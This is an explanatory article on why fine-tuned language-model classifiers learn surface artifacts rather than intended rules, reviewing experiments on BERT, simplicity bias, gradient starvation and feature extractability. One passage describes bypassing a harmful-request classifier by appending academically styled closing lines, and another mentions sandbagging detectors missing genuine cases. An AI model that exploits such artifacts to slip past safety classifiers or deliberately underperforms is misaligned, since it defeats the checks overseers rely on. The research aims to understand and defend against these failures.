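# Why language models trained on hard classification rules learn surface artifacts instead

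## What does it mean for a classifier to learn the wrong rule?

A text classifier is a program that sorts passages of text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. Most classifiers now start from a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text from large amounts of it, which developers then train on labelled examples. The labels represent a rule that the developer has in mind. Quite often the model learns a different rule, which gives the same answers on those examples but different answers elsewhere. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or reliance on a spurious correlation. An older name is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to perform simple intellectual tasks but was responding to involuntary cues from its handler.

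One well-documented case involves a test of argument comprehension that Ivan Habernal and colleagues introduced in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017). Each of its 1,970 items gives a claim, a reason for the claim, and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. Only one of the two fits, and the other makes the same reason support the opposite claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. People with no training in reasoning averaged 79.8%, and people with such training averaged 90.9%. In a 2018 public competition on the task, only one computer system scored above 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

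Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, then trained the language model BERT on the task's 1,210 training items. The best of 20 runs scored 77%, less than three points below the average for untrained humans. The median run scored 71.2%, and five of the 20 failed to train properly. The best result surprised them. The Google item requires some knowledge of monopolies, consumer choice and web redirects, which such a small training set was unlikely to have supplied.

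In 64% of all items, exactly one of the two warrants contained the word "not", and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. When trained on the warrants alone, without the claim and reason needed to form an argument, BERT still reached 71% in its best run. The researchers then balanced the data by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer swapped, so each pair of warrants appeared twice with opposite answers. Any rule that uses only the warrants must score exactly 50% on this balanced data. After training on the original items, BERT averaged 50.4% on the balanced test, and its best run reached 53.3%.

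BERT must have combined many weak cues in this experiment, and the popular summary that it just looked for "not" is too simple. A classifier that picked the warrant with "not" and otherwise guessed at random would be right about 57% of the time over the whole dataset. It would barely beat chance on the test portion, where the cue was right in only 52% of the cases it covered. Niven and Kao found other cues in common words such as "is" and "do" and in pairs such as "will not", and they observed that BERT relied less on the strongest single cue than simpler models did. They concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension." The balanced test supports that conclusion for these trained classifiers, but it doesn't show what BERT could have learned from other data.

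### From language model to classifier

Developers turn a language model into a classifier in several ways, and the intended rule reaches the model differently in each.

The simplest is prompting, in which the developer describes the categories in words, perhaps adds a few examples, and asks the model for a label. This doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, prompted newer models on the same warrant task. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.908 with four examples in the prompt and 0.865 with none. These scores are macro-F1, a measure that gives both labels equal weight and is close to accuracy when the two labels are equally common. The test used the original items, not the balanced ones, so the old cues were still there. But in the run with no examples, the model had no labels from which to learn that "not" tends to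 mark the right answer, unless the test itself was in its pretraining text.

Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT, meaning they trained its weights further on labelled examples of one task. BERT took the reason, the claim and one warrant as input and produced a vector, a long list of numbers, which an added linear layer turned into a single score, *z*₀. The same steps gave *z*₁ for the other warrant, and the probability of choosing the first was e^*z*₀ / (e^*z*₀ + e^*z*₁). Training adjusted every weight to raise the probability of the correct warrant. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to evaluate the argument, so it can learn any pattern that raises that probability.

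A linear probe leaves the model's weights fixed. The developer runs the texts through the model, records its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text), and trains a linear classifier on them. The probe can only use information the model already represents. As with fine-tuning, the labels are normally its only source of information about the rule.

### Rule, artifact and shortcut

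The 2026 study *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, which used an automated research tool from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the hypothetical example of a developer who wants to separate computer code from prose. By accident, all the code in the training data comes with Spanish text and all the prose is in English.

| | Artifact value: Spanish | Artifact value: English |
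|---|---|---|
| **Rule value: code** | Aligned example (in the training data, labelled "code") | Conflicting example (absent from the training data) |
| **Rule value: prose** | Conflicting example (absent from the training data) | Aligned example (in the training data, labelled "prose") |

The intended rule is the property the designer wants the classifier to use, here whether the text is code or prose. An artifact, or spurious feature, is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended rule, here the language. The two give the same label on an aligned example and opposite labels on a conflicting one. A shortcut is a decision rule based on an artifact. It works on the training distribution but fails when the artifact no longer predicts the label, so accuracy is higher on aligned examples than on conflicting ones. This difference is the artifact gap.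 Training data with no conflicting examples, as in the table, has perfect confounding.

The study fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the two aligned cells and tested it on the other two. The model sorted by language, so it put Spanish prose with the code.

Real artifacts are usually less visible. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) surveys the common ones. Some are single words. In tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, negations such as "never" are correlated with the label "contradiction". Other artifacts include the number of words two texts share, the position of the answer in a passage, and style. Many come from the people who write the examples. When crowd workers are asked to write a sentence that follows from a given one, they tend to delete words from the original, so sentences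 labeled "entailment" are often shorter and share many words with the original.

Whether a property counts as an artifact depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of water birds and land birds. In nature, water birds appear more often in front of water. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the correct rule would use the background, and the bird would be the artifact. The survey distinguishes such world-induced correlations from sampling-induced ones, which exist only because of how someone collected the data. Collecting more data in the same way removes neither kind.

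### Why the labels leave the rule open

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this problem and describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched the label.

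Nothing in the training pictures favours shape, so this is not a mistake by the network. Write *r*(*x*) for the label that the intended rule gives to a text *x*, and *a*(*x*) for the label that the artifact gives. Under perfect confounding, *r*(*x*) = *a*(*x*) for every training example. Training scores a classifier only by comparing its outputs with the labels, so a classifier that computes *r* and one that computes *a* get identical scores. Which one the network learns therefore depends on its architecture, its earlier training, or the optimisation procedure. Each of these builds in assumptions, and Geirhos and colleagues call their sum the inductive bias.

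Learning a shortcut is different from overfitting, the more familiar failure. An overfitted classifier does well on its training examples but badly on new ones from the same source, while a classifier that has learned a shortcut does well on both.

The usual check, an in-distribution test, misses a wrong rule because its held-out examples were collected in the same way as the training data. The test can rule out overfitting and fairly estimate accuracy as long as the texts keep coming from the same source, but a high score is little evidence of which rule the classifier learned. If the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer on 95% of the test examples, a classifier that uses only the shortcut scores 95% while getting every other example wrong. A classifier that follows the intended rule but errs on one text in ten scores 90%, so a developer who chooses by score will choose the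 classifier that learned the shortcut.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that models with nearly identical scores on an in-distribution test can generalize very differently. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the in-distribution test. On sentence pairs that swapped the subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words would judge that it does.

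A drop in scores on new data does not prove that a classifier learned a shortcut either. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) trained BERT and three similar models to identify argumentative sentences, using 17 datasets in turn. The best scores on the same dataset used for training averaged 0.79 macro-F1, and 97% of the cross-dataset scores were below that. But the datasets define an argument in different ways, so part of the drop comes from a change in the intended rule. Their other experiment gives stronger evidence of a shortcut. They deleted function words, connectives such as "because", and punctuation, which removed about half of each sentence and most of what marks it as an argument. The three standard models' cross-dataset scores fell by at most 0.02, so those models had apparently been classifying sentences mainly by subject matter.

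### Three meanings of "hard"

Shortcuts turn up most often where the intended rule is hard, but people use that word for three different situations.

In some cases the model cannot compute the rule. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, pretrained on between 1 million and roughly 30 billion words. One rule was whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, as in "The little girl likes the big dog." Only the version with the most pretraining could learn it, even though the labels in that trial were unambiguous, so a competing artifact cannot explain why the other versions failed.

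In other cases the model could learn the rule, but only from more examples than the developer has. The number it needs depends on the model. Warstadt and colleagues trained models on sentences where a grammatical rule and a surface artifact gave the same label, then replaced a small share with sentences where the two gave different labels. The model pretrained on a billion words generally switched to the grammatical rule once that share was between 0.1% and 0.3%. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the one pretrained on a million never fully switched.

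In the remaining situation, the model can compute the rule and the labels fit it perfectly, but training settles on another feature because it is more salient. Most of the RoBERTa versions learned the grammatical rules almost without error when no other feature fitted the labels. When a surface feature, such as whether the sentence was in title case, fitted them equally well, most versions followed the surface feature. Only the version trained on 30 billion words often preferred grammar, and it did not do so reliably. The Spanish code is a similar case, since a language model can easily tell code from prose. Salience is a weak explanation for now, because it only restates the outcome until someone can predict which feature a model will learn.

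One control that helps tell these situations apart is to train the same model on data in which the artifact carries no information about the label. If the model now learns the rule, the problem was salience. If it still fails, it lacks either the capability or enough examples, and telling which requires trying more data or a stronger model. Niven and Kao report that the warrant task's creators had already trained simple models on balanced data and that these scored at chance, so removing the cue was not enough to make them learn the rule. The prompted scores in *ArgBench* suggest that much larger models can now apply the same rule, so how hard a rule is depends on the model and the training set.

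### Where the conflicting cases count

A classifier that fails on one text in twenty may be good enough for sorting mail, but when developers screen for harmful requests, fraud or lies, the rare conflicting cases are often the ones they are trying to catch. The feature-strength study gives the example of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. A developer with no genuine cases to train on might generate artificial ones, and the classifier may then learn to recognise traces of the generation process and miss genuine sandbagging.

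People who want to get past a classifier also have a reason to produce conflicting examples. Anthropic researchers described a case in 2024 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's outlet for interpretability research. In the synthetic data for a classifier of harmful requests, academic formatting happened to correlate with the label "harmless". The researchers attacked the classifier with a few closing lines in that style, one of which asked for an abstract and a list of keywords. Anyone who knows of such an artifact can turn a harmful request into a conflicting example by adding a sentence to it.

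## Why does a harder rule push a model toward an artifact?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. This is usually the log-loss. If the classifier gives probability *q* to the correct label of a text, its loss on that text is −ln *q*, which is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss. Difficulty limits how much the intended rule can lower it.

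### What an ideal learner would do

An invented example makes the trade-off exact. Suppose a model can apply the intended rule with accuracy *r*. For each text it forms a guess about what the rule says, and a share *r* of these guesses are right. An artifact matches the label on a share *p* = 0.9 of the training texts. The two labels are equally common and, given the label, the guess and the artifact err independently. By Bayes' theorem, the best possible predictor adds two terms:

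ln [P(yes) / P(no)] = ± ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)) ± ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The left side is the log-odds of "yes", measured in nats. Each term on the right is positive if its feature points to "yes" and negative if it points to "no". When the two terms have opposite signs, the one with the larger absolute value determines the answer.

| Accuracy *r* on the rule | Weight of the rule | Weight of the artifact | What decides a disagreement | Accuracy on aligned examples | Accuracy on conflicting examples |
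|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.20 | The rule | 95% | 95% |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 2.20 | The artifact | 100% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 2.20 | The artifact | 100% | 0% |

When *r* falls below *p*, the learner in this simple case switches entirely to the artifact, and the artifact gap jumps from zero to 100 points. A real classifier combines many graded cues and would change more gradually. The learner in the bottom row does better on the training data by following the artifact, which gets 90% of the texts right, than by applying the rule as well as it can, which would get only 75% right.

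The artifact has some effect even in the top row. The log-odds are 5.14 nats (a probability of about 99.4%) when it agrees with the model's guess and 0.75 nats (about 68%) when it disagrees. A developer who acts only on high-confidence predictions would still miss most of the conflicting examples.

The more reliable the artifact, the more accurately the model must apply the rule to match it. At *p* = 0.99, the artifact's weight is 4.60 nats, and the model would need 99% accuracy. Under perfect confounding, the weight is infinite, and no accuracy short of 100% is enough. This calculation assumes independent errors. If the artifact tended to fail on the same texts as the model's guess, it would add less information. Still, the general pattern agrees with the wider literature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports from that literature that models tend to learn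 shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

A model that lacks the capability or the examples to apply a rule has a low *r*, and this arithmetic explains why it uses the artifact. The arithmetic can't explain why a model would use the artifact when it could apply the rule perfectly. With *r* = 1 and *p* = 0.9, the rule has infinite weight and an ideal learner ignores the artifact. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that many standard image tasks have a rule that fully determines the label, yet networks trained on them still use shortcuts. For example, hair colour determines whether a photograph should be labelled "blond".

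### When the model could learn the rule

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple functions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as a feature allows. If all positive examples have high values of a feature and all negative ones have low values, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

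The researchers then trained small networks on data with one simple, single-piece feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features the networks used, they shuffled a feature's values across the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the bands, and reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple feature.

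In a further experiment, the researchers added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, while the banded features (now with seven bands) still predicted all of them. An ideal learner would have used the banded features and scored 100% on new data from the same source. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway and scored about 95%, so simplicity bias lowered their accuracy even on in-distribution data. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports a milder effect, in which complex features can keep some of their predictive power when simpler ones are present.

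Gradient starvation could produce this bias. Under log-loss, the strength of an example's correction to the weights is proportional to 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. At the start of training, *q* is about 0.5. If the network learns the artifact first and this raises *q* to 0.99 on the aligned examples, 1 − *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Their correction is then fifty times weaker, which leaves little to teach the network the rule. Conflicting examples would still give a correction close to the maximum, because a network that follows the artifact gets them confidently wrong, but perfectly confounded training data contains no such examples.

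When a rule is harder, a network is likely to learn the artifact first. The longer the network needs to make progress on the rule, the more of the error it has already removed by using the artifact.

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for frequent features that slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defined it formally: one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in networks wide enough that their output is nearly linear in their weights. In the paper's small demonstration with points in a plane, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary when no straight line could separate the two classes. The researchers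 then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and neither longer training nor the usual forms of regularisation restored the curved boundary.

Another explanation concerns how many weight settings implement each rule. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three kinds of image network on pictures in which colour, scale, shape and orientation always changed together, so that each cue alone identified the class. They then tested the networks on pictures that mixed the cues, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another. All three kinds sorted almost entirely by colour. Two scored 33.3% on every other cue, the chance level for three classes. The third, a ResNet-20, also picked up scale, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers left colour out,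 the networks relied mainly on scale.

The researchers estimated each cue's complexity by searching for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could memorise its labels. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600, and orientation more than 273,000, which matches the order of preference. They link this to a theoretical result that the probability of getting a particular function from random weights falls exponentially with the function's complexity. Solutions based on simple cues should therefore take up much more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to reach them. Experiments on the trained networks mostly supported this. When the researchers moved the weights away from a solution based on shape, scale or orientation and resumed training, the network drifted toward colour. A network that started far from a colour solution still returned to colour.

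The evidence for this account is weaker than the ordering suggests. The ordering covers only four cues, and each cue's complexity is a parameter count for the same kind of network whose preference it is meant to explain. That is close to measuring how difficult each cue is for ResNet-20. Three architectures all prefer colour, which is better evidence that something about the cues themselves matters.

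### Varying the difficulty directly

In the experiments so far, the competing features differ in difficulty but the intended rule stays fixed. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) built a synthetic dataset, WINDMILL, in which they could make the rule itself harder. Each data point has two binary labels, A and B, and the network has to predict A. In the observational data, A influences B, so the features of B help to predict A and act as the artifact. In the interventional data, the researchers set B independently of A, which breaks the link. One parameter controls how complicated the true boundary for A is, but the boundary for B is always easier to learn.

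They trained small fully connected networks on a mixture of both kinds of data and measured the relative drop in accuracy on A from observational to interventional test points. This measure is less strict than the artifact gap because some interventional points are still aligned by chance. For a network of fixed size, the drop grew as the boundary became more complex. The drop was smaller in larger networks.

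In an easy version of the task, where a straight line could separate the values of A, ordinary training stayed robust until about 99% of the training data was observational. A strong correlation alone therefore did not cause much trouble, and the difficulty of the rule made a large difference.

WINDMILL is the most direct test of the claim that difficulty encourages shortcuts, but it doesn't show why. A complicated boundary lowers the accuracy a small network can reach by learning it, which would give even an ideal learner a reason to use the artifact. The boundary also takes longer to learn, so the network can pick up the artifact first. Either explanation would account for the same fall in accuracy. The networks were also tiny and had no pretraining, so the size of the effect can't be used to estimate its size in language models.

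### A tag beside the right answer

*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, November 2026) comes closest to testing the trade-off between *r* and *p* in language models. Jia and Wu fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice commonsense questions. Each training question had the tag "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside each of the others. Every label was correct. Developers could create a similar pattern by accident if they left quality scores or another model's ratings in their training data.

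At test time the researchers moved the high tag to a wrong option, and the models chose that option on 97–100% of questions. Models fine-tuned on the same task without tags did so on only 12–16%. The word's meaning made little difference to whether the dependence formed, since models trained with the nonsense tag "Florp" followed it just as closely. Two of the models, tested with one wording of an instruction to ignore the tag, still chose the tagged option on 97% and 100% of questions.

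With the tags removed, the models answered 72–78% of the questions correctly. They could still do the task, unlike the small networks of Shah and colleagues, which never learned the complex features. But the tag overrode that ability whenever it was present, so a test without tags would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers also varied how often the tag marked the correct option during training on multiple-choice school mathematics problems. An ideal learner should switch to the tag once it becomes more reliable than the learner's own answers. This also holds with several options if errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. The results roughly fit this prediction. When the tag was right only half the time, the models scored 81–87% on untagged problems, and curves fitted to the data put the midpoint of the switch at a tag reliability of about 0.86 to 0.94. Gemma switched later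 than the other two models (at about 0.94, against 0.89 for Qwen3 and 0.88 for Llama). It was also the most accurate without the tag, scoring 81% on untagged problems at a tag reliability of 0.90, while the others scored 67% and 69%. Gemma's higher accuracy may explain its later switch, but the causation could run the other way, since a model that relies less on the tag has more reason to keep practising the mathematics.

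Training with a perfect tag reduced accuracy on these problems further, to 32–41% when the tag was absent. This is consistent with gradient starvation if the tag removed the training signal for solving the problems. The results don't establish that harder tasks suffer more, because the mathematics and common-sense experiments also used different prompt templates and training settings. Jia and Wu decline to give a causal explanation.

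In one of Jia and Wu's control runs, a version of Qwen3 trained on general instructions followed a misleading tag on 59.7% of questions, even though it hadn't been trained on tagged questions. The tendency may therefore partly predate the tagged training, perhaps because a high reward beside an option looks like a hint. Training on untagged questions would then suppress a tendency that tagged training leaves in place. Jia and Wu mention simplicity bias as a possible cause but call it a hypothesis, since they didn't measure how complex either rule was.

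### When the artifact is not the simpler feature

Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because networks also follow artifacts that are no simpler than the rule. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers generated data from two features of the same form and made one less predictive but larger in scale. They compared networks' reliance on the larger feature with that of a statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance on it could be sensible.

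When the artifact was 64 times larger than the other feature, networks relied on it more than they should have, even though it was right 85% of the time and the other feature 90%. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. A standard image network shown pictures of a circle and a square likewise favoured the shape that covered more pixels. In text, a property that runs through a whole passage, such as its language or style, may have a similar advantage over a rule that depends on one clause, but this is a guess because these experiments used synthetic vectors and images.

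Puli and colleagues built a starker case in which the rule was perfect. One input coordinate always equalled the label, +1 or −1. Another was the artifact, which was either +10 or −10 and whose sign matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 coordinates were random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. On test data in which the artifact matched the label only 10% of the time, the model scored below 40%, with accuracy of about 90% on examples where the artifact matched the label and 30% on those where it didn't.

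The model had used the artifact for the aligned training examples and memorised the conflicting ones from their noise. Training with the log-loss tends toward the classifier with the smallest weights that still gets every example right by a fixed margin. Because the artifact's values are ten times larger, a small weight on it has a large effect, and memorising a few exceptions adds less to the overall size of the weights than putting a large weight on the rule. This also limits how much conflicting examples help, because the model can respond to the strong correction they produce without learning the rule.

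Hermann and colleagues found linear models almost unbiased, which seems to contradict this result. The difference probably comes from their data, which no classifier could label without error and which had few features that a model could use to memorise the exceptions.

Scale isn't necessary either. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) tried to make the task as easy as possible. The rule predicted every label and needed only a linear boundary, while the artifact took two values and was less reliable. They found two reasons why training could still go wrong.

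They call the first a geometric skew. As a dataset grows, a classifier that uses only the rule needs larger weights to fit every example. The researchers suspect this is because larger datasets include rarer and harder cases. If the classifier instead uses the artifact for the majority of examples, where it agrees with the rule, it needs the rule only for the few conflicting examples, which take much smaller weights to fit. Difficulty also matters here, but it lies in individual examples, since even a rule that is simple to state can have cases that are hard to learn.

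The other reason is a statistical skew that comes from stopping training after a finite time. The first updates increase the artifact's weight in proportion to 2*p* − 1, which is 0.8 when *p* = 0.9. Later updates would remove that weight, but they shrink as the loss falls, and the artifact's relative influence declines only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time. Researchers isolated this effect by copying the aligned examples in a balanced image dataset until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Copying adds no new cases to fit, so it creates no geometric skew, but the networks still relied on the artifact more.

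These effects are real but may be small when the rule is easy. Sreekumar and Boddeti built similar easy tasks and stretched the clusters of points to create a geometric skew. This reduced accuracy by less than 1%, even when 99% of the training data was observational. They attribute the difference from Nagarajan and colleagues' results to that team's focus on maximum-margin classifiers, whereas their own networks were trained by ordinary gradient methods.

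Which feature counts as easy also depends on the network. *Neural Redshift* (2024) describes an experiment on handwritten digits with a coloured band beside them, where either the digit or the colour gave the label. Networks whose initial weights favoured simple functions learned the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest when the initial weights favoured functions of medium complexity, and fell when they favoured more complex ones. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing only the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, can steer a network toward either of two image features. With enough training, the networks still came to rely mainly on the simple one.

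Models also don't always learn the artifact before the intended rule. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) identified one shortcut in the Waterbirds photographs that the network learned faster than the intended rule and another that it learned more slowly. A developer who looks only for features learned early in training would miss the slower one.

The optimisation method may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models training as a game in which each training example is a player. An example's strategy is to push the weights toward either a part of the network that detects the rule or one that detects the shortcut, and its payoff is how much the update reduces its own loss. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which all examples push toward the rule and one in which all push toward the shortcut.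 If the network has learned the shortcut first, the rule can still give the higher payoff when every example pushes toward it, but the shortcut is the safer choice for an example when the others are divided.

In this model, training that computes each update from the whole dataset settles on the shortcut, while the randomness of training on small batches can let the network escape the shortcut and learn the rule. The researchers' experiments with coloured digits are consistent with this. The networks learned colour quickly and the digit later, and smaller batches reduced the bias toward colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it. The proof relies on strong assumptions, above all that the network divides into separate parts for the rule and the shortcut. It also uses squared error instead of the log-loss and requires the training set to contain conflicting examples.

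Most of these explanations are based on networks that start with random weights, where the form and scale of the input largely determine what is easy to learn. A language model has already learned features before fine-tuning, and in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, more pretraining made models more likely to adopt grammatical rules over surface cues. Counting the pieces of a decision boundary, or the parameters a new network would need, therefore doesn't show which feature a pretrained model will learn more easily.

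## Can we predict which feature a language model will learn?

Researchers can try to predict which feature a pretrained model will learn by examining it before fine-tuning. The first attempts started from a puzzle about BERT. Simple classifiers trained on its activations could recover who did what to whom in a sentence with more than 90% accuracy. Yet fine-tuned copies of BERT often did not use this information and relied on a worse cue, shared words, as in the earlier example of the doctor and the lawyer. Only 90% of the training pairs with shared words were labeled "entailment".

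### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two factors determine which feature a model learns: how easily fine-tuning can extract each feature from the pretrained model, and how often the training data separate the artifact from the intended rule.

Their measure of extractability is the minimum description length, or MDL. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have a set of texts, but only the sender knows which ones contain the feature. The sender transmits this information as yes-or-no labels, in successively longer blocks. After each block, both sides train the same classifier on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. If the classifier gives probability *q* to the correct label, sending that label costs −log₂ *q* bits:

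MDL = sum of −log₂ *q* over all labels

A label takes almost no bits to encode when the model predicts it correctly and confidently. A feature that the model learns from a handful of examples therefore has a short description, and one that it learns slowly or badly has a long one. Because the researchers let all the model's weights change while computing the description length, it measures how quickly training can find a feature. This is a stricter test than checking whether the activations contain the feature.

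The prediction depends on the ratio MDL(artifact) / MDL(rule), which is above 1 when the rule is the easier of the two. In one pair, BERT needed 443 bits for a grammatical rule and only 28 for the artifact, sentence length, a ratio of 0.06. But the surface feature isn't always easier. BERT needed 113 bits for the rule that a verb must agree with its subject and 305 for agreement with the nearest preceding noun, a ratio of 2.7.

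The researchers first tested the idea on a small network with no pretraining, which classified sequences of ten numbers. The artifact was always the presence of the number 2. When the rule was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to extract, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples contained a 2 but no 1. When the rule was that the first and last numbers match, the network still relied on the artifact even when a large share of its training examples contained a 2 but broke the rule.

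They then built 20 pairs, each with one grammatical rule and one artifact, and fine-tuned several language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", the verb agrees with its subject (the rule) and the noun just before it is singular (the artifact). Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the rule but keeps the artifact, which makes the sentence a conflicting example. Each training set had 2,000 sentences, and the share of conflicting examples ranged from zero to 50%. The researchers scored each model by its F-score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over all these shares and all types of test sentence.

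The easier the rule was to extract relative to the artifact, the better the models did. Lovering and colleagues report rank correlations between the two of 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. A network that had only pretrained word vectors showed almost no relationship (0.14), partly because it couldn't learn nine of the 20 rules. When the rule was easier to extract than the artifact, BERT and T5 learned the rule even with no conflicting examples in the training data.

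These correlations are strong, but they come from only 20 pairs, all generated from templates. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pretrained Models* also found that for T5, the description length of the rule alone, which measures the rule's difficulty, predicted the score better than the ratio did, with a correlation of −0.91. The researchers didn't vary extractability while holding the features fixed, and they say they haven't shown that it is the cause. To compute the ratio, a developer must already know the artifact and have texts in which it occurs without the rule, and anyone who has such texts could simply add them to the training data.

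The pattern extends to reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text if the prompt had the intended feature and negative text if it didn't. With no conflicting prompts in training, GPT-2 earned more reward on conflicting test prompts when the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. Harder features required more conflicting prompts in training. When the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the artifact was the word "review", 5% of the training prompts had to contain the artifact alone before GPT-2 stopped following it. A feature based on counting whitespace required 50%. At that level, GPT-2 did badly even on prompts with both features, perhaps because it had learned to write negative text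 every time. The researchers excluded training runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe only training that broadly worked.

### Why both quantities matter

Description length also suggests a reason why extractability and evidence can substitute for each other. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest complete description of the training labels. That description has two parts: the decision rule itself, and whatever information is still needed to correct its errors. Suppose a decision rule takes *K* bits to describe and leaves *e* bits of uncertainty per label. With *n* training examples, the total is *K* + *ne*. The intended rule gives the shorter description when

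*n* × (*e* of artifact − *e* of rule) > *K* of rule − *K* of artifact

For example, suppose the intended rule predicts every label but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the artifact. If the artifact matches 90% of the labels, it leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label, and the intended rule is favoured after about 2,100 examples. If the artifact matches 99%, it leaves 0.08 bits per label, and the intended rule is favoured after about 12,400 examples. If the artifact matches every label, it leaves no uncertainty, so no amount of data favours the intended rule.

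Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks trained on partly synthetic data switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor. Their theory also predicts that more training data can do harm, because a complicated cue that is unreliable outside the training data may begin to save more bits in encoding the labels than it takes to describe. A pretrained model that already represents grammar should need fewer extra bits to describe a grammatical rule, which would fit Warstadt and colleagues' results on pretraining.

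### One number per feature

When two features are perfectly confounded, the training data can't favour either one, so which one the model learns depends only on its own tendency to learn one over the other. The feature-strength study of August 2026, which the example of Spanish code and English prose comes from, measured this tendency for 37 binary features of text. They include marks such as capital letters or a single emoji, style such as hedging and formality, structural features such as whether a passage argues for a thesis, and behaviours such as lying, sycophancy and refusal.

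Any two features form a 2 × 2 grid, like the one for language and code. The researchers could build 663 of the 666 possible grids. For each, they trained a classifier on two diagonally opposite cells, where the features agree about the label, and tested it on the other two, where the features disagree. They then swapped the two diagonals, which gave 1,326 contests. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

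Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and a short program inserted the mechanical features, such as capital letters. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics, so topic did not predict the label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked both feature values in every passage. The researchers equalised passage length in the test cells but not in the training cells.

They fine-tuned the model to read a passage and answer X or Y, without explaining what the letters meant. They also trained linear probes on the original model's activations, averaged over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the passage.

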